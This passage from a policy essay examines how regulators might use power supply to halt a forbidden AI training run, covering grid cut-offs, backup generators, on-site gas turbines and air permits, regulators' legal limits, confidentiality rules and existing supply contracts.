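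Cutting off a data centre's grid power could take minutes. But batteries usually keep the data centre running until its backup generators start, and the generators can run for as long as they have fuel. To stop the chips at once, a regulator would therefore need an order that also covered the generators.

Cutting off a site's electricity would also stop everything else running there. Suppose a company is training a forbidden model on 20,000 of a site's 50,000 chips, while the other 30,000 serve hospitals and banks. Cutting the whole supply would stop all 50,000. Cutting it by 40 per cent may not stop the training, because the site's owner decides which chips to turn off and could choose the ones that serve the hospitals.

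A legal order telling the owner to stop the training run would be much more precise than cutting the power, which would be a last resort if the owner refused. Even then, training software regularly saves its progress, so the owner could move the files to another site and continue.

### On-site turbines and their air permits

AI developers have strong financial reasons not to wait for the grid. At October's international price for B300 servers, about $75,000 a chip, 50,000 chips would cost $3.75 billion. If the chips lost their value evenly over five years, each idle month would cost about $62 million. A month's electricity for a 100-megawatt site would cost less than $6 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. A developer could pay several times the normal price for power and still gain by starting a month earlier. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) studies the off-grid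 options for such sites across the continental United States.

A data centre that runs entirely on its own gas turbines has no grid connection for a utility to cut, but it needs a constant supply of gas, so the pipeline company could shut it down instead. Batteries give much less independence, because a site using 100 megawatts would empty a 400-megawatt-hour battery in four hours.

In the United States, turbines that are a large source of air pollution also generally need one permit to be built and another to operate. The operating permit lasts no more than five years. The operator has to monitor and report its emissions, and if it exceeds its limits, the environmental agency can fine it or ask a court to stop the turbines.

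These limits can restrict computing indirectly. If a site has 100 megawatts of turbines but its permit lets them run at full power for only half the hours in a year, they can supply an average of 50 megawatts. In Texas, ERCOT can order large users onto their backup generators, but its orders don't override emissions limits. A site whose generators had used up their permitted hours would have to reduce its load instead.

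An air permit is therefore a continuing lever, even at a site with no grid connection. It works slowly, because the operator can challenge the agency's decisions, and an old permit usually stays in force while the agency considers a renewal application filed on time. The agency also has to base its decision on pollution, so it would have no obvious reason to intervene if a developer trained a dangerous model with power from turbines that met every pollution limit.

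### Regulators without authority over AI

Electricity regulators' legal duties also give them no reason to examine what an AI model can do. In its June order, FERC acknowledges that it can regulate only what Congress has authorised, which includes interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. States control retail sales and the siting of data centres. Under the Texas law, the state's commission must support business development, avoid wasted infrastructure and keep the grid reliable.

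Sharing information with an AI regulator could be difficult too. Texas treats customer-specific information that ERCOT collects from utilities under the law as confidential. Unless the law changes, an AI agency might not be able to see which sites had applied for the most power.

Existing contracts are another obstacle. A data centre with a 15-year supply contract could demand compensation if the seller stopped deliveries for a reason the contract didn't allow. Regulators have also been reluctant to change the terms for sites already connected. Texas requires its cut-off equipment only for users that connect after 2025, and FERC told PJM to avoid disrupting existing commercial arrangements. Ireland's policy covers only new applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025).

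A legislature could authorize an AI regulator or a court to order a utility to cut off a site's electricity, and require every new connection agreement to include a clause that lets the utility comply. Developers would then know the risk before they built. They would also have another reason to expand existing sites instead of building new ones, unless the law treated an expansion as a new connection, as Texas does for its 75-megawatt threshold.
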